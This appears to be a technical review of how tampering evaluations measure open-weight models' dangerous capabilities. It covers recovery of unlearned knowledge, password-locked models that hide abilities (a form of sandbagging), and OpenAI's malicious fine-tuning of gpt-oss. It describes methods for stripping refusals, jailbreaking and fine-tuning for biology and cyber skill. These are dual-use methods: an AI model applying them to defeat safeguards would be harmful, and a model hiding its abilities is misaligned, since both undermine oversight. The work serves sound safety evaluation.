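Conversation may also recover more from models trained to forget. All the prompt attacks on the 65 models used a single message. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports tests in which unlearned models could correct their answers to WMDP-Bio questions. Under one of the three strategies, guessing would score 50% over two rounds, the result of a second guess at each missed question (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2). The models typically scored around 70%. The gain is far smaller than what fine-tuning recovers, but it suggests that even the best prompt results in the eight-method experiment understated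 what prompting can recover.

Studies also disagree about which kind of tampering better predicts the results of prompt attacks. In the experiment with 65 models, those results correlated more closely with the results of fine-tuning on harmless text than with those of fine-tuning on biology papers. Fan and colleagues found the reverse with their twelve methods. Robustness to prompt attacks was more closely associated with robustness to relearning from hazardous text than with robustness to unrelated fine-tuning. They suggest that prompt attacks and relearning both target the forgotten subject, while unrelated training disturbs the weights more or less at random. Both findings may hold in their own settings, since Fan and colleagues used one kind of prompt attack and their harmless data were classification and mathematics tasks instead of encyclopedia articles. But a tester with a new model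 cannot know in advance which finding applies.

Che and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning and prompting might also defeat a safeguard in different ways, and that the correlation could then disappear for a model with another architecture or a new kind of safety training. Fan and colleagues' check on the larger Qwen model did not include prompt attacks, so it can't show whether the correlation holds for that model.

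Even within those 65 models, the forecasts did not carry over well to a different set of questions. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own test of dual-use biology on the models. Scores on that test had a correlation of 0.64 with WMDP-Bio scores, so WMDP-Bio accounted for about 41% of the variation. Most of the tampering results predicted the remaining variation only weakly, except those from pruning and harmless fine-tuning. A company that wants to forecast how new prompts will affect a particular dangerous ability should therefore measure the effects of tampering with a test of that ability, and not rely on results from WMDP-Bio.

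## Whether a high score was revealed, taught or an artefact

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a dangerous-capability test in three ways. It may reveal an ability the model already had. It may teach the model something new. Or it may produce an artefact, meaning that the model gets better at the test without getting better at the subject, for example by learning that the longest answer is often correct. All three can contribute to the same rise.

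The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but the explanations predict different results when a tester changes the training data, the model or the questions.

| Check | Latent ability | Newly taught | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on facts unrelated to the training data | Score rises | Score stays low | Score may rise |
| Give the same training to a model known to lack the ability | Little or no rise | Similar rise | Similar rise |
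| Ask for the answers without showing any options | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain shrinks |

No single check separates all three, so testers need at least two.

### Testing on facts the training left out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used the first of these checks on unlearned models. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. The fact is gone only if the weights would look the same had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

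I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by experiment. They collected questions about largely unrelated facts, divided them into five groups of 157, and trained a model to forget all five. They then fine-tuned the model on the answers to four groups and tested it on the fifth. One set of questions asked for the years of twentieth-century events. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 does not help to work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, so if the model can answer the fifth group again, the knowledge was almost certainly still in its weights.

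Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, including RMU. For facts the model had learned in pre-training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy, by this measure:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Because the original model gets the same retraining, any benefit from practising the question format should raise both scores. But the measure does not correct for guessing, which makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it is. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would put the unlearned model at about 62%. After correcting for guessing, the models would know about 60% and 49% of the answers. The unlearned model would then have recovered about 81% of the knowledge, so unlearning had hidden most of it rather than removed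 it.

The result was different when Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then applied the unlearning methods. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. This makes the high figures for pre-trained facts more credible, because the procedure does not bring back "forgotten" knowledge in every case. It also suggests that experiments on invented facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is, though the researchers tried only one such dataset.

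They also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays in the same way. Its best score on the held-out group was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. With so few questions, luck can easily move a score by five points or more, so the retraining taught the model little or nothing about the held-out birthdays.

Small flaws in the questions can change the outcome. In an early draft of Deeb and Roger's paper, a few of the invented names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the information. Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates in response to a reviewer's question, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

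WMDP has a similar problem because some of its questions overlap. For example, two almost identical questions ask about the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, so a model trained on one could answer the other. Deeb and Roger filtered out overlapping questions so strictly that only 785 of the 3,260 on biology and cybersecurity were left. A tester who splits the original benchmark at random into training and test questions can't tell how much of a gain was taught.

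Failing to recover facts with this method also does not prove that they are gone. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that retraining on some would not bring back the rest. Retraining also works poorly as a test for skills, because practising some programming tasks helps with others, which leaves no independent group of tasks to hold out. This is a serious gap for cybersecurity, where much of what testers want to measure is skill.

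### Models with a known hidden ability

Nobody knows an ordinary model's full ability, so researchers have no baseline for judging a fine-tuning result. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it did not. The score with the password measures what the model can do. The researchers then fine-tuned the model without the password and measured how much of the ability came back.

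A model can possess an ability without exhibiting it. It exhibits the ability if it does well on typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do well. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

Fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and mathematics. The general-knowledge exam MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a full solution contains much more information than one answer letter. Fine-tuning worked on MMLU even though the researchers had trained the model to keep answering badly when the prompt included a correctly answered example, which made prompting with an example ineffective.

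On two of the four tasks, scores rose slightly even when the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on the weak model's answers. Those answers are unlikely to have taught it to do better than the weak model, so the training probably weakened the lock.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the locked model's programming ability but did poorly on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never solved a problem, so there were too few successes to reward. A tester who has no good example answers and gets no improvement from reinforcement learning therefore shouldn't conclude that the ability is absent.

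Passwords may be easier to get around than whatever hides abilities in real models. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their models had been specially trained to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the good answers easier to recover. In a toy experiment with very small models, unlocking took two to four times as much data when the lock was trained in from the start as when it was added by fine-tuning, though the amount was still small.

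*The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) continued this work. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, cite it as one of the studies in which training models to stop refusing also restored password-locked abilities. In their own experiment, refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests went down. They note that earlier studies often used training data much closer to the tests. If that explains the difference, removing refusals is not a general way to uncover hidden abilities.

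Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested two password-locked versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and several unlocked models. Prompting did not reliably restore the locked abilities. Fine-tuning on one correct solution from the relevant test restored them in both locked models, but it also raised the scores of some unlocked models. Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks, and another unlocked model gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions.

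The largest discrepancy was on a set of capture-the-flag exercises, where fine-tuning raised one locked model's score by about 35 points and the password raised it by only 13. The password may not have brought out everything the model could do, or the model may have learned something about the exercises from training on the solution. The researchers also kept the highest-scoring stage of training, which favours lucky results. Fine-tuning therefore removed the lock very effectively, but the rise in score was a poor measure of how much capability the lock had hidden.

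### How much information the training supplied

Another approach is to measure how much a model had to learn from its training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. Before the model trains on an example, they record its loss ℓ = −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. A model that guesses among four options has p = 1/4 and a loss of 2 bits. Excess description length (EDL) adds up these losses over n examples and subtracts what the final model would lose on n new ones:

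EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test

where L_test is the final model's average loss on new questions.

Two invented models both start with a loss of 2 bits per question, train on 100 questions and end at 0.5 bits. The first drops to 0.5 after five questions, so its EDL is (5 × 2 + 95 × 0.5) − 100 × 0.5 = 7.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 questions, with an average loss of 1.25 bits, so its EDL is 125 − 50 = 75 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the second absorbed ten times as much information.

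A latent ability should look like the first case, where the model can already respond in several ways and only needs to learn which one the tester wants. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", which could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One training example shows the model which kind of answer is wanted without teaching it any arithmetic. If the training answers are random, the model has nothing general to learn, so its loss on new questions never falls and the EDL is about zero.

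The researchers also report that, as the training set grows, the EDL per example falls steadily for a latent ability but rises at first for a new one. They tested this on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with models of up to 14 billion parameters. When they first taught a model the underlying skill in another notation, the information it needed for the target task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence for the measure, because the researchers knew which models had the skill.

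Two other papers support the idea that revealing an ability takes very little information. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that a single example can unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance when the ability is already there. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how many parameters are trained, and reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen ones closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At two bytes each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as two lines of text, which is far too little to store a textbook's worth of new facts.

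Nobody has yet shown that EDL gives the right answer for hazardous biology or hacking. Its value also depends on the training method, and the theory does not cover reinforcement learning. EDL measures only how well a model predicts the answers, not how it does so. A model that learns a very short rule such as "choose the longest option" from a few examples would therefore look much like one that has recovered a latent ability.

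### Controls for a fine-tuning test

The simplest control is to fine-tune on harmless text, as Che and colleagues did. This largely rules out teaching, but a higher score can still be an artefact. Unlearning may disrupt a model's handling of biology questions so badly that it can't compare the answer options. Fine-tuning that repairs this would let the model use hints in the wording again, raising its score even if the knowledge was gone.

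As another precaution, Che and colleagues used the same prompt or perturbation for every question, but a high score could still come from the model following a general rule, such as preferring long answers. The tester should therefore choose the modification using one set of questions and measure its effect on another.

Holding out whole topics is a stricter version of the same precaution. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 examples from one area of mathematics or one group of MMLU subjects and tested them on the others. The hidden ability usually came back in all the other areas, even when each had its own password, but the results varied on MMLU. Such broad recovery is hard to explain as new knowledge, since training on chemistry answers wouldn't teach a model history. The models could still have improved by learning how to take the test. Taylor and colleagues found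 that training the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B on one programming solution raised its reasoning score by 10 points, as much as training it on a reasoning example did.

Giving the same training to a model that lacks the ability deals with both problems, because that model should gain as much from teaching and test practice as the one under examination. The difference between the two gains is then a rough estimate of what was latent:

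latent part ≈ rise in the tested model − rise in the model without the knowledge

If training on the same data raises an unlearned model's score from 26% to 66% and the score of a model that never had the knowledge from 26% to 34%, the estimate of latent ability is 40 − 8 = 32 points. The two models have to be similar in other respects. If the comparison model is weaker, it may learn less from the data, and the tester would then mistake some of what the unlearned model was taught for latent ability.

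How much a model improves can depend more on its state before the training than on what the training contains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a striking example with two snapshots of the same model, OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its pre-training on 3.9 trillion tokens and the other from 5 billion tokens later. Both received reinforcement learning on the same responses with random rewards, which carried no information about which responses were right. The later snapshot's score rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the earlier one never got above 9.5%. The average gains with these responses were far smaller, at 4.5 points for the later snapshot and 0.6 for the earlier one.

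For hazardous biology, it is hard to find a model that lacks the knowledge but is otherwise comparable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models from scratch without text on dual-use biology, along with an unfiltered model of the same size. Few testers can do this for the model they are testing. An easier comparison is with the original model before unlearning, as in Deeb and Roger's recovery rate. This shows what the training adds for a model that already has the knowledge, but not what it would add for one that doesn't.

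### Shortcuts, memorised answers and formats

Multiple-choice questions often contain hints. If the longest option is correct 40% of the time, a model with no knowledge of biology can score 40% by always choosing it. After the usual correction for guessing, its score would still be 20%, which would be mistaken for real knowledge.

The best evidence of this in WMDP comes from its cybersecurity questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines 28 of them after an attack on an unlearned Llama model. The attack raised accuracy on 21 questions, and the correct answer was the longest option in 11 of those but in only one of the other seven. This fits the idea that part of the "recovered knowledge" was better guessing. However, the sample is small, and a split at least this uneven in the same direction would happen by chance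 about 9% of the time.

Testers can look for shortcuts by deleting the question and showing the model only the options. If a modified model still scores well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, the options contain clues to the answer. However, a knowledgeable model may be using those clues to work out what the question was. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut, or because it infers that the question is about recycling, which takes some knowledge. BenchMarker therefore flags a question only if models can answer it from the options alone and their reconstruction of the question does not match the real one.

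O'Brien and colleagues prepared two reduced versions of WMDP-Bio. One keeps only questions that are harder to answer through shortcuts. The other is a cloze test, in which the model completes an answer without seeing a list of options. If fine-tuning raises the score on the full benchmark much more than on these versions, much of the gain probably comes from the format.

Training data that resembles the test causes a different kind of artefact. Taylor and colleagues trained models on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, and in most cases their success rate rose to nearly 100%. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the sequence it had seen. An opponent that varied its responses would have shown whether the models had learned to play. The same could happen with a hacking exercise that has a fixed target, or a biology benchmark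 whose questions paraphrase the papers used for fine-tuning.

A model's score may also rise because the model learns to answer in the format the grading program requires. Donoway and colleagues show that this tends to happen early in training, before the model has learned much about the task, and they recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Testers can also first fine-tune the model on harmless questions in the same format, then count only further gains as possible evidence of dangerous knowledge.

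### Does it matter where the ability came from?

The source of a high score matters when the claim is about what a model contains. If a developer says that unlearning removed hazardous knowledge, and fine-tuning on biology papers then produces a high score, the developer can fairly reply that the papers taught the model the answers. The claim is refuted only if the model recovers facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

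The distinction also helps predict what an attacker could get. To teach a model a fact, the attacker must already have it or a document that contains it. When an ability is latent, the attacker can recover information they did not supply, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment, where training on some facts brought back others. Donoway and colleagues add that revealing an ability may take so little data and computing power that people with few resources can do it, while the barrier to teaching one is higher and more predictable.

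An attacker who can cheaply train a model to find vulnerabilities can use that ability whether or not it was latent in the original weights. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of possessing an ability excludes abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out and that people with access to the weights could exploit. These abilities are part of the risk of an open-weight release, so a tester who subtracted everything the fine-tuning had taught would understate what people could do with the released model.

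The line between revealing an ability and teaching it is also blurry. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a language model gives almost every string of text some probability, so strictly speaking it could already produce nearly anything. The paper proposes asking what the model can reach within a limited budget. Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of attempts. It will probably fail a single trial, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Training that makes it solve the task routinely has revealed an ability in the paper's sense. If the original model would have needed a billion attempts, it makes more sense to say that the training created the ability. Where to draw the line depends on how many attempts a tester considers practical. The check doesn't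 work for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing will usually find the right answer within a few attempts.

Counting everything that training can teach goes too far in the other direction, because with enough data and computing power an attacker could teach many different models the same thing. The more useful comparison is between the cost of starting from the new model and the cost of starting from one that is already available. If C(M, s) is the cost of bringing model M to a score s, then publishing a new model saves an attacker

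saving = C(best existing model, s) − C(new model, s)

or nothing, if the existing model is cheaper. Suppose it would cost $2,000 to bring the new model to a worrying score and $2,500 to do the same with a model that anyone can already download. The release saves the attacker $500, even if the whole ability was latent. If the existing model would need $50,000 of training, the release saves $48,000, even if every part of the ability had to be taught.

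Testers can estimate this saving by giving the best existing open-weight model the same fine-tuning and the same test. They should still remove artefacts from both scores, because learning to pick the longest answer can raise a model's score without making it more useful to an attacker.

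## How strong the simulated attacker should be

How hard it is to raise a model's score to a worrying level depends on the attacker. A company with its own reinforcement learning software can modify a model in ways that a hobbyist with one graphics card can't, and a virologist can spot errors in training data that a programmer would miss. Every tampering result therefore depends on assumptions about the attacker's skill, data and money.

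### Typical and worst-case attackers

An attacker with more resources, including money, skill and data, can do everything that one with fewer can, so the highest score an attacker can get from a model never falls as resources increase. A low score in a thorough test with large resources is therefore evidence that weaker attackers would also score low, and a high score in a test with small resources means that stronger attackers could score at least as high. However, a low score with small resources doesn't rule out risk from stronger attackers, and a high score with large resources doesn't show how many people could reach it.

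The argument for simulating a typical attacker is that most people who download a model are not experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if they could, and only 10 of them know how to modify it. A safeguard that stops the other 990 is worth having, but a worst-case test would not measure that benefit.

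The same report adds that highly motivated attackers are a concern, and a single success with biological weapons could be catastrophic. Sharing also weakens the case for simulating a typical attacker, because once one of the ten uploads a modified model, the other 990 can download it.

Even a worst-case test needs a limit, because trying every kind of tampering would take a prohibitive amount of computing, as Casper and colleagues point out. An attacker who could build an equally capable model from scratch also gains little from downloading one. The strongest attacker worth simulating is therefore someone who can modify the model extensively but could not have built it.

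Developers now choose which attacker to simulate, and most don't simulate one. Casper and colleagues found no tampering evaluations in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models. They worry that, without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well only in the tests they run. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their evaluation criteria, and most met none.

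### OpenAI's seven-figure attacker

OpenAI simulated an attacker near the upper limit of strength before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model with 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call their method malicious fine-tuning (MFT): fine-tuning a model, as a test, to be as dangerous as possible. Their attacker knows machine learning well, has strong reinforcement learning software, can collect specialist data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. They assume this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

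A seven-figure attack budget is large for a model the size of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that run would have cost about $4.2 million, and $1 million would buy about a quarter as many hours. An attacker at the top of the seven-figure range could therefore afford as much computing as OpenAI used, and would fall short mainly in expertise and data. The budget is an assumption about the attacker, not an amount OpenAI spent. OpenAI left estimating the cost of such fine-tuning to later work.

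Wallace and colleagues used the reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its closed reasoning models. Few attackers have anything as good. But gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning before release, so they expected targeted gains in dangerous subjects and no large change in general ability.

### Biology with the refusals removed

To remove the refusals, the researchers gave the model an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on these requests fell to nearly 0%, and its score on a test of graduate-level science stayed the same. They kept this version separate so they could compare it with versions that received further training.

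For the biology version, the researchers combined the same refusal training with practice in searching the web while working on biology problems. The training material included public and in-house question sets, and some of it took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have. Early experiments had shown that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment), so the researchers also had OpenAI's closed model o3 insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. They tested the model on four benchmarks other than WMDP-Bio, because the training material included WMDP's biology questions and a high score on it would have been meaningless.

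| Test | Task | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline, from 0% before |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two |
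| ProtocolQA | Short answers about errors in published protocols | 54%, with a median expert at 42% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers about errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below the baseline |

The released model scored 0% on Gryphon Free Response because it refused every question. It rarely refused on the other three tests, because their questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones.

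OpenAI wrote TroubleshootingBench for this study because ProtocolQA uses published protocols, which a model might have seen in training. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols that they had used and that were not available online, then wrote three questions about each. Twelve experts answered one question per protocol, and their 80th-percentile score is the baseline. With 52 questions, each is worth almost two percentage points, so small differences between models on this test mean little.

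Wallace and colleagues also compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on everything else. According to the model card, however, o3 was best on tacit knowledge too. The difference may be because the paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one.

The rival open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. After the researchers used jailbreaks to get past the models' refusals, all three scored within the margin of error of the modified gpt-oss on Gryphon Free Response. Kimi K2 roughly matched it on tacit knowledge, and DeepSeek was slightly behind it on ProtocolQA. gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the rivals only on TroubleshootingBench, where it led even before the malicious fine-tuning.

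SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies the risks of biotechnology, worked with OpenAI on four further tests covering dangerous pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also had the models design biological molecules and carry out tasks as agents, and its staff red-teamed them by hand. Across all this work, it found that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave less deep answers, a difference that automated tests alone would have understated.

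### Little gain in cybersecurity

For the cybersecurity version, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. The model could run commands and search the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. OpenAI had classed most of its challenges as high-school, university or professional level, and the researchers kept the professional ones for the final test.

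The model's score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and was still 3 percentage points below o3's. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger internal model and having gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these methods added more than 4 points.

Wallace and colleagues then ran the models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. OpenAI rated four of the ranges easy and one medium, and expected that a security professional could solve them all. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some runs succeeded with hints, while OpenAI writes in the model card that no model solved any of the ranges even with them.

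An attacker who fails once can try again. To estimate how much this would help, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of professional challenges that gpt-oss solved at least once in k attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If attempts are independent, α is 1. With p at 10%, an attacker then needs 14 attempts for a 75% chance of at least one success. If α is 0.5, the attacker needs 174. For gpt-oss, the curve reaches 75% at an estimated 367 attempts per challenge. OpenAI's standard test used only 16 attempts, so this estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

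Making 367 attempts would cost $734 even at $2 each, which an attacker with a seven-figure budget could easily afford. Detection is a bigger obstacle. Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, for example when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. But they expect that needing so many attempts would deter someone who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

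### Why biology rose and cybersecurity did not

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. Neither could help much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in the cyber tests, so there was nothing to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model made 74% of its attempts without trying to use it, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4% of attempts.

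Most of the failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks on a computer, not from a lack of security skills. The model ran slow commands until its time was up, made mistakes in using its tools, gave up on promising approaches and guessed the answer. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long computer tasks, and training it on 264 more challenges helped little.

If removing refusals and adding a browser gave most of the improvement in the biology score, an attacker with far less than $1 million could have achieved most of it too, because the released gpt-oss can already use a browser and removing refusals is cheap. On the curve S(B), the biology score rose steeply at small budgets and much more slowly after that. Testing only an attacker with a seven-figure budget would have hidden this, which is a good reason to report the version without refusals separately,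 as OpenAI did.

### How close the test came to the worst case

The study supports two claims about gpt-oss as of August 2025. The first is that even a strong attacker could not bring the model to the level OpenAI calls High, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second is that the release added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. Both claims depend on how close the fine-tuning came to making the model as dangerous as this attacker could make it.

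The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous but did not fine-tune its rivals. Wallace and colleagues reply that they lacked the capacity to repeat the training on every model, and that most of the differences in treatment favoured gpt-oss. A rival that still did better was therefore more capable. The team also tested a commercial research tool, apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate roughly how much browsing might help a rival model.

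Their reply is right as far as it goes. Let g be the measured score of the modified gpt-oss and r that of a rival as released, and let g* and r* be the best scores that the same attacker could get from each. Then

true lead = g* − r* = (g − r) + (g* − g) − (r* − r)

Testing the rival model without fine-tuning it makes its score r too low, which overstates gpt-oss's lead, g − r. That error is on the safe side for a developer who wants to show that the lead is small. But if fine-tuning fails to bring out some of gpt-oss's ability, g is too low, which understates the lead. Suppose gpt-oss scores 60% after fine-tuning and the rival scores 57% without it, but the rival could reach 62% with fine-tuning. If better fine-tuning could raise gpt-oss to 63%, the true lead is one point, not the measured three. If it could raise gpt-oss to 75%, the true lead is 13 points.

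There are several reasons to think g was too low. The researchers list small training sets, simple scaffolding and an incomplete range of skills. For example, the cyber training included many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Earlier studies had found that letting one agent delegate to others can improve results, but the scaffolding for gpt-oss did not allow this. In the model card, OpenAI describes its capture-the-flag results as probable lower bounds.

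GLM-5.3 improved greatly on GLM-5.2 after Z.ai trained it on cyber tasks, which strengthens this objection for cybersecurity. Z.ai had a newer model and many more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. Still, the small gain OpenAI found in 2025 seems specific to gpt-oss and the 264 challenges used in the test, so testers should not assume that cyber fine-tuning adds little to other models.

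OpenAI had also filtered hazardous documents, especially on biosecurity, out of the pre-training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues did not restore any of this data. They acknowledge that doing so might have raised the scores, because many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. But they point to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After both models were trained not to refuse, they performed about equally well on biology. The researchers take this as a sign that attackers would get no quick gains from further pre-training on biology.

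The comparison is reasonable evidence about the effect of halving ordinary biology data, but weak evidence about the effect of removing hazardous documents. A model may learn a widely discussed fact equally well from half the texts that contain it, but the filter may have removed every text that contains a rare fact. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without text on dual-use biology scored low on tests of hazardous knowledge. Adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens did not undo this, so missing documents can make a large difference. Someone with a seven-figure budget could pay for much more training, if they could find suitable documents.

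Because OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, its conclusion also depends on its earlier judgment that o3 was below the High capability threshold. The modified gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, as the nonprofit AI evaluator METR (2025) points out. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests how well a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. Much of the case that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended on its ability to do that task.

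It is sensible to give weight to protocol troubleshooting, because novices are likely to get stuck there. It is also an ability that better training data might improve. OpenAI added such data to its fine-tuning and the model still scored below the median expert, which is some evidence that the shortfall was real.

In a conference version of the paper, Wallace et al. (2026) reworded their conclusion to say that the release's "net new harm" is limited. The experiments measured answers to test questions and performance in exercises rather than harm, and most of the exercises were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. The researchers also caution that ease of fine-tuning and other differences between models could matter.

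### Outside review of OpenAI's test

OpenAI designed the simulated attack on gpt-oss, ran it, and decided what the scores meant for its own product. It had the best tools for raising the scores but a commercial interest in keeping them low. An outside group would have been more independent, but without OpenAI's training software it would have simulated a weaker attacker.

OpenAI had outsiders review its method. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, 17 of them from METR. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. METR asked, for example, for training data closer to the protocol test and for figures that separate refusals from inability, and OpenAI supplied both. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for the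 High level.

The review was limited. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. The first results the reviewers saw came from malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini, not gpt-oss. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, although it says the approval process did not change its conclusions. METR's review is good evidence that the method had no obvious gaps that OpenAI could fix in a few weeks, but it is not an independent measurement.

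METR also describes a case that OpenAI's simulated attacker does not cover. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publish the result. Someone else could then start from the improved weights without paying for the retraining. OpenAI's definition excluded actors with more resources than its seven-figure attacker, even if they meant no harm. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with how people use open-weight models, since they routinely build on one another's versions.

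### Comparison models that are out of date

OpenAI's study began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main open-weight model to compare with gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out over a few weeks while the study was still under way. They were too late for SecureBio's tests, so OpenAI ran its own comparison with gpt-oss. It concluded that they had caught up with the modified gpt-oss on tests relevant to biological weapons.

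All of these models are now long out of date, and so is o3. SaferAI found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, as The Next Web reported, and Z.ai and Moonshot have since released stronger models. The conclusion that gpt-oss adds little is, if anything, better supported than it was in 2025, because attackers have better models to start from. Developers cannot apply that conclusion to a new release without repeating the whole evaluation with current rival models and current methods.

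### The low-budget attacker

Most people who want to misuse an open-weight model have far less than $1 million to spend. In October 2026, Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, described her team's study of what attackers with fewer resources could do. The team evaluated several open-weight models and found their abilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. Guerra said removing the safeguards was "actually pretty trivial and low-cost", and she considers it within reach of many capable actors.

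Guerra's account in the interview supports the claim that removing refusals takes few resources. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending against abliteration, supports it too, and puts the time required at minutes on consumer hardware. But Guerra named no models and gave no costs or scores, so her account can't show how well the modified models did on any particular task or how much a larger budget would have added.

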